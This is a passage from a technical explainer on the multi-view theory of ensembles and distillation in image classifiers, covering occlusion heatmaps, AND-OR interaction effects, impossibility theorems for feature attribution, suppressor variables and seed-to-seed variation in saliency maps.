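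A single-view image still contains some of the weaker view. In the main text, that view's strength is about *k* to the power −0.01, which is 0.93 for 1,000 classes and hardly counts as missing. The appendix allows weaker traces, such as *k* to the power −0.2, which is 0.25 for 1,000 classes. The theorems hold only when *k* is sufficiently large, so the proofs describe an idealised limit, and their constants shouldn't be applied directly to a dataset like ImageNet.

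### How training picks a view

The network in the proofs is a small convolutional network with *m* grids of weights, *w*ᵢ,₁ to *w*ᵢ,ₘ, for each class *i*. Its logit for that class is

*F*ᵢ(*X*) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(⟨*w*ᵢ,ᵣ, *x*ₚ⟩).

The angle brackets mean multiplying each weight by the corresponding number in the patch and adding up the products. The function σ is zero for negative inputs, grows with the fourth power of small positive inputs and grows linearly for larger ones, so it suppresses weak signals and passes strong ones.

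The starting weights are random, so for each view one of the grids matches it best. Let Λ be the strength of that best match. While Λ is small, each training step increases it by an amount proportional to σ′(Λ), the slope of σ, which grows as Λ³. A small lead therefore widens quickly. Suppose both views are equally strong in the images, and the wheels start with a match of 1.1 and the windows with 1, in arbitrary units. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the windows' match has grown only to about 2.4 by the time the wheels' match shoots up.

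From then on, the network gives the correct class a high probability for every image with clearly visible wheels. An image's influence on the weights for its own class is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that probability. Images with wheels therefore almost stop affecting those weights, and the network never learns windows as well as wheels. There are too few images without clear wheels to teach the network about windows, so it memorises those images by their random noise.

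A fair test of the theory with occlusion maps should use images that the network did not see in training. In the proof, the memorised noise lies in patches where the learned view is only faintly present. An occlusion map for a memorised training image would therefore highlight those patches and leave out the clearly visible windows.

The seed decides which view wins, but one view can be more likely to win than the other. If each view occupies one patch and the wheels are 1.5 times as strong as the windows, the windows win only if their initial match is more than 2.25 (1.5²) times that of the wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker view has some chance of winning, but their lower bound on that chance shrinks as the number of grids grows. For some classes, nearly all seeds could lead to the same view.

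### The theorems and real accuracy

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that all four kinds of model classify every training image correctly, with a probability that approaches 1 as *k* grows. The models differ in their error rates on new images. The table compares the theoretical rates with those that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100.

| Model | Views learned per class | Error in the theory | Error if μ is 20% | Measured error |
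|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | About 10% | 18.49% |
| Ensemble | Both | At most 0.001μ | At most 0.02% | 15.31% |
| Distilled from an ensemble | Both | At most 0.001μ | At most 0.02% | 16.19% |
| Self-distilled | Both for about half the classes | At most 0.26μ | At most 5.2% | 16.44% |

The single network's error is about half of μ because half of the single-view images show the view it didn't learn. The self-distilled student learns one view of each class from its own starting weights and also learns its teacher's view. For half of the classes these two views are the same, so the student lacks a quarter of all views. This result also assumes that the two views of a class are equally strong.

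The measured errors fall in the order the theory predicts, but the real ensemble removed only about 17% of the error, whereas in the theory an ensemble removes almost all of it. Most of a real classifier's mistakes must therefore have some cause other than a view that one seed missed and another found.

Distilled networks also differ from one another more than the theorem implies. If they had learned every view, averaging them would not improve accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100, averaging ten distilled networks added 0.7 to 2.1 points of accuracy, depending on the network, while averaging ordinary networks added about 3 to 5. Distilled networks therefore seem to share more features than ordinary ones do, but probably not all of them.

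### What covering a patch does in the theory's network

The logit in the theory is a sum over patches, and no patch affects another patch's term. If someone replaces patch *p* with zeros, its products with the weights are all zero. Since σ(0) = 0, the patch then contributes nothing, and every other term stays as it was. The occlusion score is therefore

*F*ᵢ(*X*) − *F*ᵢ(*X* with *x*ₚ = 0) = Σᵣ σ(⟨*w*ᵢ,ᵣ, *x*ₚ⟩),

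which is exactly the patch's contribution to the logit. Covering several patches gives the sum of their individual scores, and the Shapley values for a zero fill are the same numbers. It would be hard to design a network that suited occlusion better.

Allen-Zhu and Li also show that after training the logit for a new image is approximately

*F*ᵢ(*X*) ≈ Φᵢ,₁*Z*ᵢ,₁(*X*) + Φᵢ,₂*Z*ᵢ,₂(*X*),

where Φ measures how strongly the network has learned a view and *Z* is the total strength of that view in the image. For a view the network never learned, Φ is close to zero. A logit map would therefore be bright where the learned view appears and dark almost everywhere else, including over the view that the network didn't learn.

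Real image classifiers are not additive in this way. Their layers combine information from different parts of the image before computing the logits, so covering the wheels can change how much the windows contribute to them. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the patches in their model could also stand for the output of an earlier layer in a deeper network. In that case, setting a patch to zero would mean switching off internal activity at that position, which painting a square on the photograph does not do.

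### One view or two

A small calculation shows how the number of learned views affects a map. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "car" and "truck". The truck logit is always 0, and each learned view adds 8 to the car logit when visible. The probability of "car" is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−*F*)), where *F* is the car logit. The table gives this probability, with the logit in brackets, for a photograph that shows both wheels and windows.

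| Model | Nothing covered | Wheels covered | Windows covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned wheels only | 0.9997 (8) | 0.5 (0) | 0.9997 (8) | 0.5 (0) |
| Learned wheels and windows | 0.9999999 (16) | 0.9997 (8) | 0.9997 (8) | 0.5 (0) |
| Ensemble of five wheel networks and five window networks | 0.9997 (8) | 0.98 (4) | 0.98 (4) | 0.5 (0) |

Covering the wheels lowers the one-view network's car probability by almost 0.5, so its map has a bright spot over the wheels. Covering either view halves the two-view network's car logit, from 16 to 8, but lowers its probability by only 0.0003, so its map looks empty on the same colour scale. The two-view network has learned more about cars, but someone who judged the probability maps by eye would conclude that it relied on nothing in particular.

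The two-view network's map also depends on what else is in the photograph. If the wheels are out of sight, the car logit starts at 8, and covering the windows lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.5. The windows are now bright on the map, although the network has not changed. Rescaling the first map would make the 0.0003 drops visible, but in practice small disturbances from the fill value could easily be larger than those drops.

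The ensemble's tolerance depends on how its members divide between the views and how the software combines their outputs. With nine wheel networks and one window network, covering the wheels leaves an average logit of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. With an even division, the table's probability of 0.98 comes from averaging logits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem; averaging probabilities would give 0.75.

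### Testable predictions

For photographs that the networks did not see in training, the theory leads to these predictions:

1. When several views are visible, networks that differ only in their seed should often produce different logit maps, each bright over the views that the particular network learned.
2. A network's maps for one class should highlight the same views in photograph after photograph. Its mistakes should be concentrated in photographs where those views are out of sight.
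3. Covering the learned view should destroy a one-view network's prediction. Ensembles and distilled networks should tolerate the covering of any single view and fail only when all the views are covered.
4. The logit maps of distilled networks should highlight more views than those of ordinary networks and vary less between seeds. Self-distilled networks should fall in between.
5. Distilled networks should produce fainter probability maps than ordinary networks when several views are visible, and brighter ones when only one view is visible.

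The prediction about mistakes is a stronger test than the prediction about differences between seeds, because it connects the map to errors that researchers can count without one. Differences between seeds, which Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate with car heatmaps from ten networks, could have many causes besides different views.

Part of what the theory implies for ensembles holds for any networks. The occlusion score is a difference between two logits, so when an ensemble averages logits, its logit map is exactly the average of its members' maps. Finding several bright regions in the ensemble's map therefore gives no information beyond the members' maps.

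The third prediction is less firm for single networks because it assumes two views per class. Allen-Zhu and Li use two views to simplify the mathematics, and they note that with more views each network would learn a subset. A network that had learned three views out of six could still classify an image correctly with any one of them covered. Evidence that single networks tolerate covering would count against the two-view version but not against the general theory.

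### Extensions and disputes

How a network is trained may also change the predictions. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same data model to study augmentation, which means making random changes to training images. Some changes, such as cropping an image or blanking out a square of it (CutOut), can remove one view. Li and colleagues prove that a single network trained this way learns both views of every class, while a network trained without augmentation learns one. CutOut covers part of a training image much as occlusion covers part of a test image, so networks trained with it should tolerate occlusion better and produce fainter probability maps.

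This result fits poorly with the original experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their ResNets with both random cropping and CutOut. If those alterations had made every network learn every view, averaging the networks should not have helped, yet it raised accuracy by several points. Perhaps the blanked squares seldom removed a whole view, or real classes have more views than the alterations could expose. Either way, it would take experiments, rather than the theorems, to determine whether an ordinary trained classifier has learned one view per class or many.

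Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, challenge the theory's account of self-distillation. If each student adds its own views to its teacher's, using each student as the next teacher should keep raising accuracy. They ran three rounds in 12 settings, with two network designs on CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes. The first round improved accuracy in 11 settings, but only two settings improved in every round. In one typical case, accuracy was 95.57% for the original network, then 95.84%, 95.60% and 95.59% for the successive students.

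The results count against the simple idea that feature sets keep growing, but less strongly than they may seem to. If each round supplied half of the views still missing, each gain would be half the size of the one before. The first gains were mostly between 0.05 and 0.3 points, so later ones would be hard to distinguish from the variation between runs, which was often around 0.1 points. Allen-Zhu and Li themselves reported that repeated self-distillation brought only very small gains. The cases where accuracy fell are harder to reconcile with the theory. One network's accuracy fell from 94.50% to 94.26% and then to 94.16%.

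Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation works by leading training to flatter minima, which are sets of weights where small changes hardly affect the training error. A training method that seeks flat minima directly did better than the best self-distilled student in three of their four combinations of network and augmentation. This account makes no prediction about which parts of a car a network uses. It and the multi-view theory could both be true, since a network that has learned two views per class may well be less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

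There are rival explanations for why ensembles work. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes work by Fort and colleagues in which networks with different seeds settle into separate low-error regions, with barriers of high error between them. The review also cites a finding that methods that need less computation can recover much of an ensemble's benefit. Other researchers interpret ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, which weights many possible models by how well they fit the data. Fort's account and the Bayesian one agree with Allen-Zhu and Li that different seeds give different solutions, but neither requires those solutions to correspond to visible parts such as wheels or windows, so evidence that ensembles work doesn't specifically support the multi-view theory.

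The same gap appears in work applying the theory to language. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a fixed amount of text. Their extrapolations suggest that averaging several small models could beat a single model of any size. Distilling eight models into one kept 83% of the improvement. They cite the multi-view theory as the explanation, but they measured prediction error, not which features each model had learned. Changing only the order of the training data between models gave most of the benefit. In Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs, the order doesn't matter because every step uses all the data, and only the starting weights vary.

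Different seeds don't always produce different solutions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks for data made of nodes and links, and reports that the members of an ensemble don't learn different functions. Most of the ensembles' modest gain came from averaged predictions being slightly more accurate. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's view that ensembles need the right structure in the data, but it means researchers need to check whether seeds produce different solutions for each kind of data and network.

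Checking for multiple views in photographs requires a way to find which views a network uses on a given image, and the original theory does not include one. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) points out this omission and proposes looking for separate parts of an image that each support the prediction. It also argues that showing the result of an analysis as a single heatmap amounts to assuming that the prediction rests on a single view.

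## What can be proved about the limits of a single map

An example with two image regions and a yes-or-no output shows what a heatmap must leave out. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "car" and 0 otherwise, and only the wheels and the windows can affect its output. An OR network outputs 1 if at least one of these regions is visible, while an AND network outputs 1 only if both are. The table compares them with a network that always outputs 1.

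| Network | Both visible | Wheels only | Windows only | Neither | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Always "car" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Covering either region alone doesn't change the OR network's output, so occlusion gives it the same blank map as a network that ignores the picture. Shapley values distinguish those two networks, but they give the OR and AND networks identical maps. A region adds 1 to the OR network's output only if it is revealed first, and 1 to the AND network's output only if it is revealed second, so its average contribution is a half in both.

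The trouble is that four outputs describe the network's behaviour, and two scores can't determine four outputs. One more run of the network often settles the matter. Covering both regions together separates the OR network from the indifferent one, and showing the wheels alone separates OR from AND. If *v* is the output with only the listed regions visible, the quantity to compute is

*I* = *v*(wheels, windows) − *v*(wheels) − *v*(windows) + *v*(neither).

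The interaction between the two regions is 1 for the AND network, −1 for the OR network and 0 when the regions add their contributions. In the earlier example, the "car" probabilities give 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.10 = −0.30, so the wheels and windows partly substitute for each other.

The number of such queries grows quickly. A 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells. If any one of three cells is enough for the answer, covering two of them changes nothing, so all three must be covered together, and there are 18,424 sets of three. Real photographs can contain several sufficient regions, so this problem can arise in practice.

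Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested attribution methods on this kind of logic. They trained small networks on formulas built from AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true), and added irrelevant inputs. A sound map should give every input the answer depends on a higher score than any irrelevant one. In their earlier experiments, no method did this in every scenario. The extended test covered 14 methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM but not plain occlusion. Many did worse when the answer depended on several inputs together than when the inputs were redundant.

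### Describing a network by ANDs and ORs

When single scores lose the combinations of regions, one remedy is to report those combinations, an idea that Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed over several years. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) approximate a network's output on a masked image by a sum of AND and OR effects, each defined on a set *S* of regions. An AND effect counts only if every region in *S* is visible, while an OR effect counts if at least one is.

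The AND effects on their own come from game theory, where they are known as Harsanyi dividends:

*I*(*S*) = Σ over subsets *L* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) · *v*(*L*).

For two regions, this is the quantity *I* above, and it also explains the table. Occlusion assigns a region the full value of every effect it takes part in. The Shapley value instead divides each effect equally among the regions involved, as *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains. When the OR network is written with AND effects only, the effects are 1 for the wheels, 1 for the windows and −1 for the pair. Occlusion therefore gives the wheels 1 − 1 = 0, and Shapley gives them 1 − ½ = ½.

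Zhang and colleagues computed these effects for four convolutional classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the strongest average activity and switched those on and off in all 1,024 combinations. Only a small number of the 2,048 possible effects were large. The average number of large effects per input ranged from about 10 to 79 across all the models they tested, which included language models and a classifier of 3D shapes. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.997).

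A close match is guaranteed with enough effects, so the informative finding is that so few suffice. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) notes that the alternating signs in the formula are the only ones that make the effects add up to the right output on every masked input. They would do this even if the outputs were random numbers. When *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) calls a measure of interactions faithful, it means that the effects reconstruct the outputs in this way, which is much weaker than being faithful to the network's computation.

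Even that finding needs some care, because the procedure looks for short descriptions. A set of regions can have both an AND effect and an OR effect, so there are more unknowns than outputs to fit. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes how the software picks the split with the smallest total size, but sometimes splits tie. For example, the network from the previous section that had learned two views gives a car logit of 16 when both are visible, 8 when one is and 0 when neither is. "Wheels 8, windows 8" fits these outputs exactly, and so does "either one 8, both together another 8". The total is 16 each time. The first description contains no OR effect, although either view alone is enough for the network to classify the image as a car.

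Whether two features "add up" or "substitute for each other" also depends partly on the scale used for the output. Zhang and colleagues use log odds, which in this two-class example equal the car logit, so *I* for the pair is 0. If the output is measured as a probability, *I* is about −0.5.

In practice, *n* also has to stay small, because all 2ⁿ combinations must be run. In the photograph experiments, the other 15 blocks remained visible throughout. Computing the effect of a ten-block set requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that slight noise in the outputs can greatly change such high-order effects. Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that effects should be few whenever the average output rises steadily and smoothly as more regions are uncovered, but their bound depends on how much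 positive and negative effects cancel, which they measured rather than derived.

Many of the same effects recurred across images in a network trained to detect eyeglasses. Zhang and colleagues marked nine parts of the face in 50 photographs, and a list of 100 common effects covered 83% of the large effects in an average photograph. They also trained two networks on separate halves of a dataset. The networks shared over 70% of the strength of single-block effects, but about a third for effects involving six blocks. This bears on the multi-view theory, which predicts that separately trained networks will often rely on different features, but blocks this coarse can't show whether both networks responded to the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues say that AND–OR effects are not the only possible representation, and that these effects are properties of the network as a whole, not of particular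 neurons.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, proves that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing. Its counterexamples contain no interactions, so interactions are not the only obstacle.

The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, which can be a single picture, such as a grey one, or a collection of pictures whose outputs are averaged. Here, a method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley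 methods, have both properties. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions *g*ⱼ, the two properties leave no freedom. With a single baseline *x*′, the score of feature *j* has to be

*g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ′).

The score uses only the function's values at the two end points, so it does not depend on what the function does between them or just beyond. For example, let *t* be the contrast of a car's wheels, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the photograph. In network A, the wheels contribute *t* to the car logit. In network B, they contribute 2*t* until *t* reaches 0.75, and then their contribution falls at the same rate. Both contributions are 1 at *t* = 1, so the wheels score 1 in both networks. But if the contrast increases slightly to 1.1, A's contribution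 rises to 1.1 while B's falls to 0.8.

Anyone who has only the score must answer "would more contrast help?" the same way for both networks. If they say yes with probability *p*, they are right about A with probability *p* and about B with probability 1 − *p*. These sum to 1, as with a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that no test based on the scores can guarantee rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers that sum to more than 1. They apply this result to judging how a model behaves near a given input, finding spurious features (ones that happen to go with a class in the training data), and recourse (finding a change to the input that would alter the decision).

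As worded, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover plain occlusion, because occlusion isn't complete. The AND network's scores sum to 2 and the OR network's to 0, while the total change is 1 in both cases. Their argument still applies to occlusion, though, because they build their counterexamples from sums of one-feature functions, and on such models occlusion gives the same scores as integrated gradients and SHAP. Covering one feature changes only its own term, so its occlusion score is *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ′), with the fill value as the baseline.

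A plain gradient also lacks completeness, and it would distinguish network A from network B, since the slopes at the photograph are 1 and −2. But it has proven failures of its own, such as feature leakage, in which a map marks places where a feature appears only in other images. Falling outside the theorem therefore doesn't show that a method is reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which ranks the internal parts of language models, shows that its scores are neither complete nor linear, because adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing the method computes, so the theorem does not apply to it.

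These are worst-case results. They show that the class includes models for which the method fails, but not that training on photographs tends to produce such models. They therefore do not establish that maps of real classifiers are usually no better than chance. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the properties of the method alone.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to rankings of features that carry nearly the same information. If equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, no single ranking can place one above the other and be both stable across the models and faithful to each of them. Wheels and windows would be such a pair under the multi-view theory, since the random seed determines which of them a network learns. There would then be no correct answer to whether networks in general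 rely more on wheels or windows, though there could still be one for each network.

### Inputs that matter without being evidence

The simplest networks of all just add up weighted inputs. There, occlusion measures each contribution exactly, and a map can still mislead.

Suppose a network must tell white cars from black ones. Let *z* be +1 for white paint and −1 for black, and let η be the strength of the daylight, which has nothing to do with the paint. In suitable units, the brightness of the car door is *x*₁ = *z* + η and the brightness of the road beside it is *x*₂ = η. The road alone gives no information about the colour of the car. Yet a network with weights 1 and −1 is right every time, because

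*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z* + η − η = *z*.

In dull light, with η = −2, a white car's door has brightness −1 and the road has brightness −2. The output is 1, which is correct. Covering the road with a fill value of 0 changes the output to −1, so the network classifies the car as black. The road's occlusion score is 1 − (−1) = 2. Covering the door instead raises the output to 2, so the door scores −1. This map shows the road as evidence for "white" and the white door as evidence against it. In bright light, with η = 2, the road scores −2 and the door scores 3 for the same car.

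*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls an input like the road a suppressor variable, which means that it improves predictions without being predictive on its own. The paper suggests that in photographs, lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the one being classified could be suppressor variables.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores for a noisier version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, where the disturbances on the two inputs are correlated but not identical. In one of their settings, with a correlation of 0.8, the best possible linear classifier has weights of about 0.70 on the informative input and −0.71 on the suppressor. It is right about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the informative input alone and 50% for the suppressor alone. The suppressor therefore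 improves accuracy when combined with the informative input, but a reader who took the size of each weight as an amount of evidence would rank the suppressor first.

Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Wilming and colleagues did not analyse plain occlusion, but for a linear model its score is the weight times the difference between the input and the fill value. If the fill value is the average, this equals the score they derive for the standard form of SHAP. Four approaches gave the suppressor a score of zero, and all four use statistics of the training data as well as the model.

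Whether a score for the road is an error depends on what the map is for. Haufe and colleagues want an important feature to have a statistical association with the class, and the map fails by that standard. It succeeds by the causal definition of use given at the start, because changing the brightness of the road's pixels changes the network's output. Haufe and colleagues are uneasy about calling this "use". In a noise-free case like this one, a change in daylight alters the door and the road together and leaves the output unchanged. Occlusion alters the road alone, which no change in daylight could do. A heatmap therefore shows how the output responds to the road alone, but not that it stays the same when the door and road change together.

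Deletion tests can't detect the problem. Covering the suppressor makes the classifier perform worse, so a map that highlights the suppressor will score well on a test that uses large drops in performance as the sign of a faithful map.

### What repeated queries can establish

Even with these limits, each score on an occlusion map correctly measures how much the classifier's output changes when a given region is covered. Errors arise when someone uses the score to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once someone has stated the task concretely, running the model many times on inputs chosen for that task can do better than elaborate attribution methods.

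For the networks in this section, one run with the contrast at 1.1 distinguishes network A from network B, and four runs show whether wheels and windows substitute for each other in a given photograph. A claim about cars in general requires runs on many photographs. If covering the wheels never changes the answer in 59 randomly chosen photographs of cars, one can say with 95% confidence that it changes the answer in fewer than 5% of such photographs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 photographs. These bounds hold for any network design, but only for the chosen fill and the kind of photograph sampled.

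Suppressors require a different check, using labelled photographs, because querying the network cannot show whether the road's brightness is related to the colour of cars. A researcher can measure the road's brightness in each photograph and test whether it predicts the class. Combined with an occlusion test, this distinguishes an input the network only corrects for from one it treats as evidence.

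Tests that use only a network's outputs cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same output for every possible image, even if only one of them contains a wheel detector.

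## What people read into heatmaps, from cars to controlled studies

Allen-Zhu and Li support the multi-view theory with pictures as well as proofs. One figure shows heatmaps of car photographs from ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks and from the ensemble of all ten. They present it as a sign that the networks "detect car images through different reasonings" and that car photographs therefore contain several views. The views they have in mind are headlights, wheels and windows.

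### The car pictures

In the 2020 version of the paper, neither the caption nor the discussion of the figure names the attribution method. The appendix on experiments explains how Allen-Zhu and Li trained and distilled their networks, split the channels and generated artificial data, but not how they made the heatmaps. They could be occlusion maps, Grad-CAM maps or something else. This omission matters because the patch size, the choice between logits and probabilities, and the use of training photographs could each change which parts of a car the heatmaps highlight.

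Allen-Zhu and Li describe the photographs only as "some car images". They don't say how they chose them, and they report no measure of how much the maps differ. Such a measure would need a baseline, since two maps of the same network can also differ. Bansal and colleagues changed occlusion maps considerably by changing only the patch size. A difference between maps from two seeds means little until someone shows that it is larger than the difference caused by patch size.

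A few photographs are enough to show that separately trained networks can have different heatmaps. But the theory also predicts that each network favours the same view from one photograph to the next. If one network's bright area moved between wheels, windows and headlights across photographs, the figure could look the same, but the theory would be wrong about why the heatmaps differ.

Another figure shows what some channels, or feature maps, respond to in layer 23 of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Allen-Zhu and Li took it from an earlier paper. Microsoft's article for a wider audience reprints channel pictures of cars and horses but leaves out the heatmaps. The channel pictures are closer to the theory's subject than heatmaps are because they show features inside the network. But they only show what activates a channel, and a channel can respond to headlights without affecting the car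 logit.

The channel pictures also don't fit well with the two-view version of the theory, in which a network learns one view per class. Allen-Zhu and Li present the pictures, which all come from one network, as evidence that its features capture different views. If one ResNet-34 has channels for several parts of a car, two networks may share many views, which would make the predicted difference between their maps smaller and harder to see.

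### Discarding most of the channels

Allen-Zhu and Li's numerical test of the multi-view assumption is more informative than the heatmaps. It uses CIFAR-100 and ResNets with three blocks of layers. They freeze the early layers of a trained network and use the output channels of those layers as the input for new networks. In version (a), they freeze the first block and train the other two from scratch. In version (b), they freeze the first two blocks and train only the third.

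They then reduce this input in two ways. Splitting gives each new network only some of the channels, such as a different eighth for each network. Averaging merges every two, four or eight channels into one, so each network receives a blurred summary of all the channels. In each setting, they train eight networks and also measure their accuracy as an ensemble. The table shows some of the results.

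| Network | Input to each new network | Single network | Ensemble | Gain from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-10 (a) | All 160 channels | 81.23% | 84.05% | 2.82 points |
| | 20 of the 160 | 80.12% | 83.51% | 3.39 |
| | 20 averages of eight | 80.63% | 83.69% | 3.06 |
| ResNet-28-2 (b) | All 64 channels | 76.12% | 79.63% | 3.51 |
| | 8 of the 64 | 69.21% | 78.20% | 8.99 |
| | 8 averages of eight | 68.85% | 72.90% | 4.05 |
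| ResNet-28 (b) | All 32 channels | 70.49% | 74.47% | 3.98 |
| | 8 of the 32 | 63.28% | 72.17% | 8.89 |
| | 8 averages of four | 63.89% | 68.03% | 4.14 |

Removing seven eighths of the channels from the widest network lowers a single model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The drop is larger in the small ResNet-28, from 70.49% to 63.28% with one quarter of the channels, but even there the ensemble recovers most of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this strong evidence that the data has multiple views, even at intermediate layers, and that an ensemble combines these views when each member misses some.

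Part of the recovery is built into the design, however, because eight networks that each receive a different eighth of the channels together still receive all of them. With averaged inputs, no network gets channels that the others lack. Single networks do about equally badly with split and averaged inputs, but ensembling adds about 9 points with split inputs and only about 4 with averaged inputs, which is close to what it adds when nothing is removed. So most of the recovery seems to come from giving the members different inputs. In the theory, the members receive the same inputs, and the random seed alone makes them learn different views.

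The test therefore shows that the channels are redundant. Many subsets of them carry enough information to classify most images, and networks that use different subsets complement one another. The test doesn't show that the redundant pieces are wheels and headlights, because each channel covers the whole picture. After Allen-Zhu and Li discard 140 of the 160 channels, each of the remaining 20 still covers the wheels, windows and headlights, and the new layers can build a detector for any of these parts from them. Similarly, printing a colour photograph of a car in black and white reduces it from three channels to one without removing the wheels.

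Testing whether the parts of a car are views would require training some networks on photographs with the wheels hidden and others on photographs with the windows hidden, then checking whether each group stays nearly as accurate as networks trained on the full photographs. Even a positive result would only show that the remaining parts are sufficient when a network has to rely on them. Finding out which parts a network uses when all of them are available would take a further experiment.

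### How much maps vary between seeds

Other researchers have measured what the car figure only illustrates. The largest set of measurements comes from Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 networks of the same design with different seeds, made a saliency map from each one for the same image, and compared the average map μ with the standard deviation σ at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

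SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where the double bars mean squaring the values at all pixels, adding them up and taking the square root. A ratio above 1 means that what the 30 maps have in common is larger than the typical departure from it. The table gives the average ratios on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
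| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image, and DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. For every method except Grad-CAM, the variation between seeds was at least about as large as the shared signal. The networks were similarly accurate, with the ResNet18s scoring between 87.4% and 89.1% on validation images. In one photograph of a golf ball, the areas highlighted for two networks hardly overlapped. Woerl and colleagues say they chose that example by hand to show a large difference.

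The multi-view theory roughly predicts the ratio of average to standard deviation. If half the networks' maps highlight only the wheels and half only the windows, with the same brightness and area, each region has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ratio is 1. If each network learns one of three views, the ratio falls to 0.71, and if each learns two of the three, it rises to 1.41. Noise unrelated to views lowers these figures. Most of the measured values are in or below this range, so they are compatible with the theory, but they are just as compatible with maps that are simply noisy, as raw gradients are known to be.

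The Grad-CAM result is harder to reconcile with the theory. With two competing views, a ratio of 2.36 would require the same view to win in about 92% of the networks. The theory allows this, but combining the networks in an ensemble would then bring little improvement. A more mundane possibility is that Grad-CAM is too coarse to show the difference. On 128-pixel images, the last layer of a standard ResNet18 has only 4 by 4 cells, so a car's wheel and the window above it can easily fall in the same cell.

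To find out where the variation comes from, Woerl and colleagues also gave every ResNet18 the same starting weights and varied only the random choices during training. The ratio for gradient maps rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the noise shrank by only about a sixth relative to the signal. In Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs, all the variation comes from the starting weights. If these gradient maps reflect learned views at all, the proofs therefore leave out a large part of what determines which views a network learns.

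In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, adding channels made the maps more consistent, while adding layers made them less consistent. The effect of adding channels has a parallel in the theory, where the proven chance of the weaker view winning shrinks as the number of weight grids grows. Woerl and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that a network with many channels averages over many paths from input to output.

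They did not include occlusion and left masking methods to future work, apart from an initial experiment with an optimised mask, which seemed less sensitive to training noise. One obstacle is the amount of computation occlusion needs. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, slid squares of three sizes over every pixel position of 224-pixel images, which takes about 150,000 runs per image for each network. For their 60 networks this took around two hours per image, so they used Grad-CAM and LIME instead of occlusion to compare maps between seeds.

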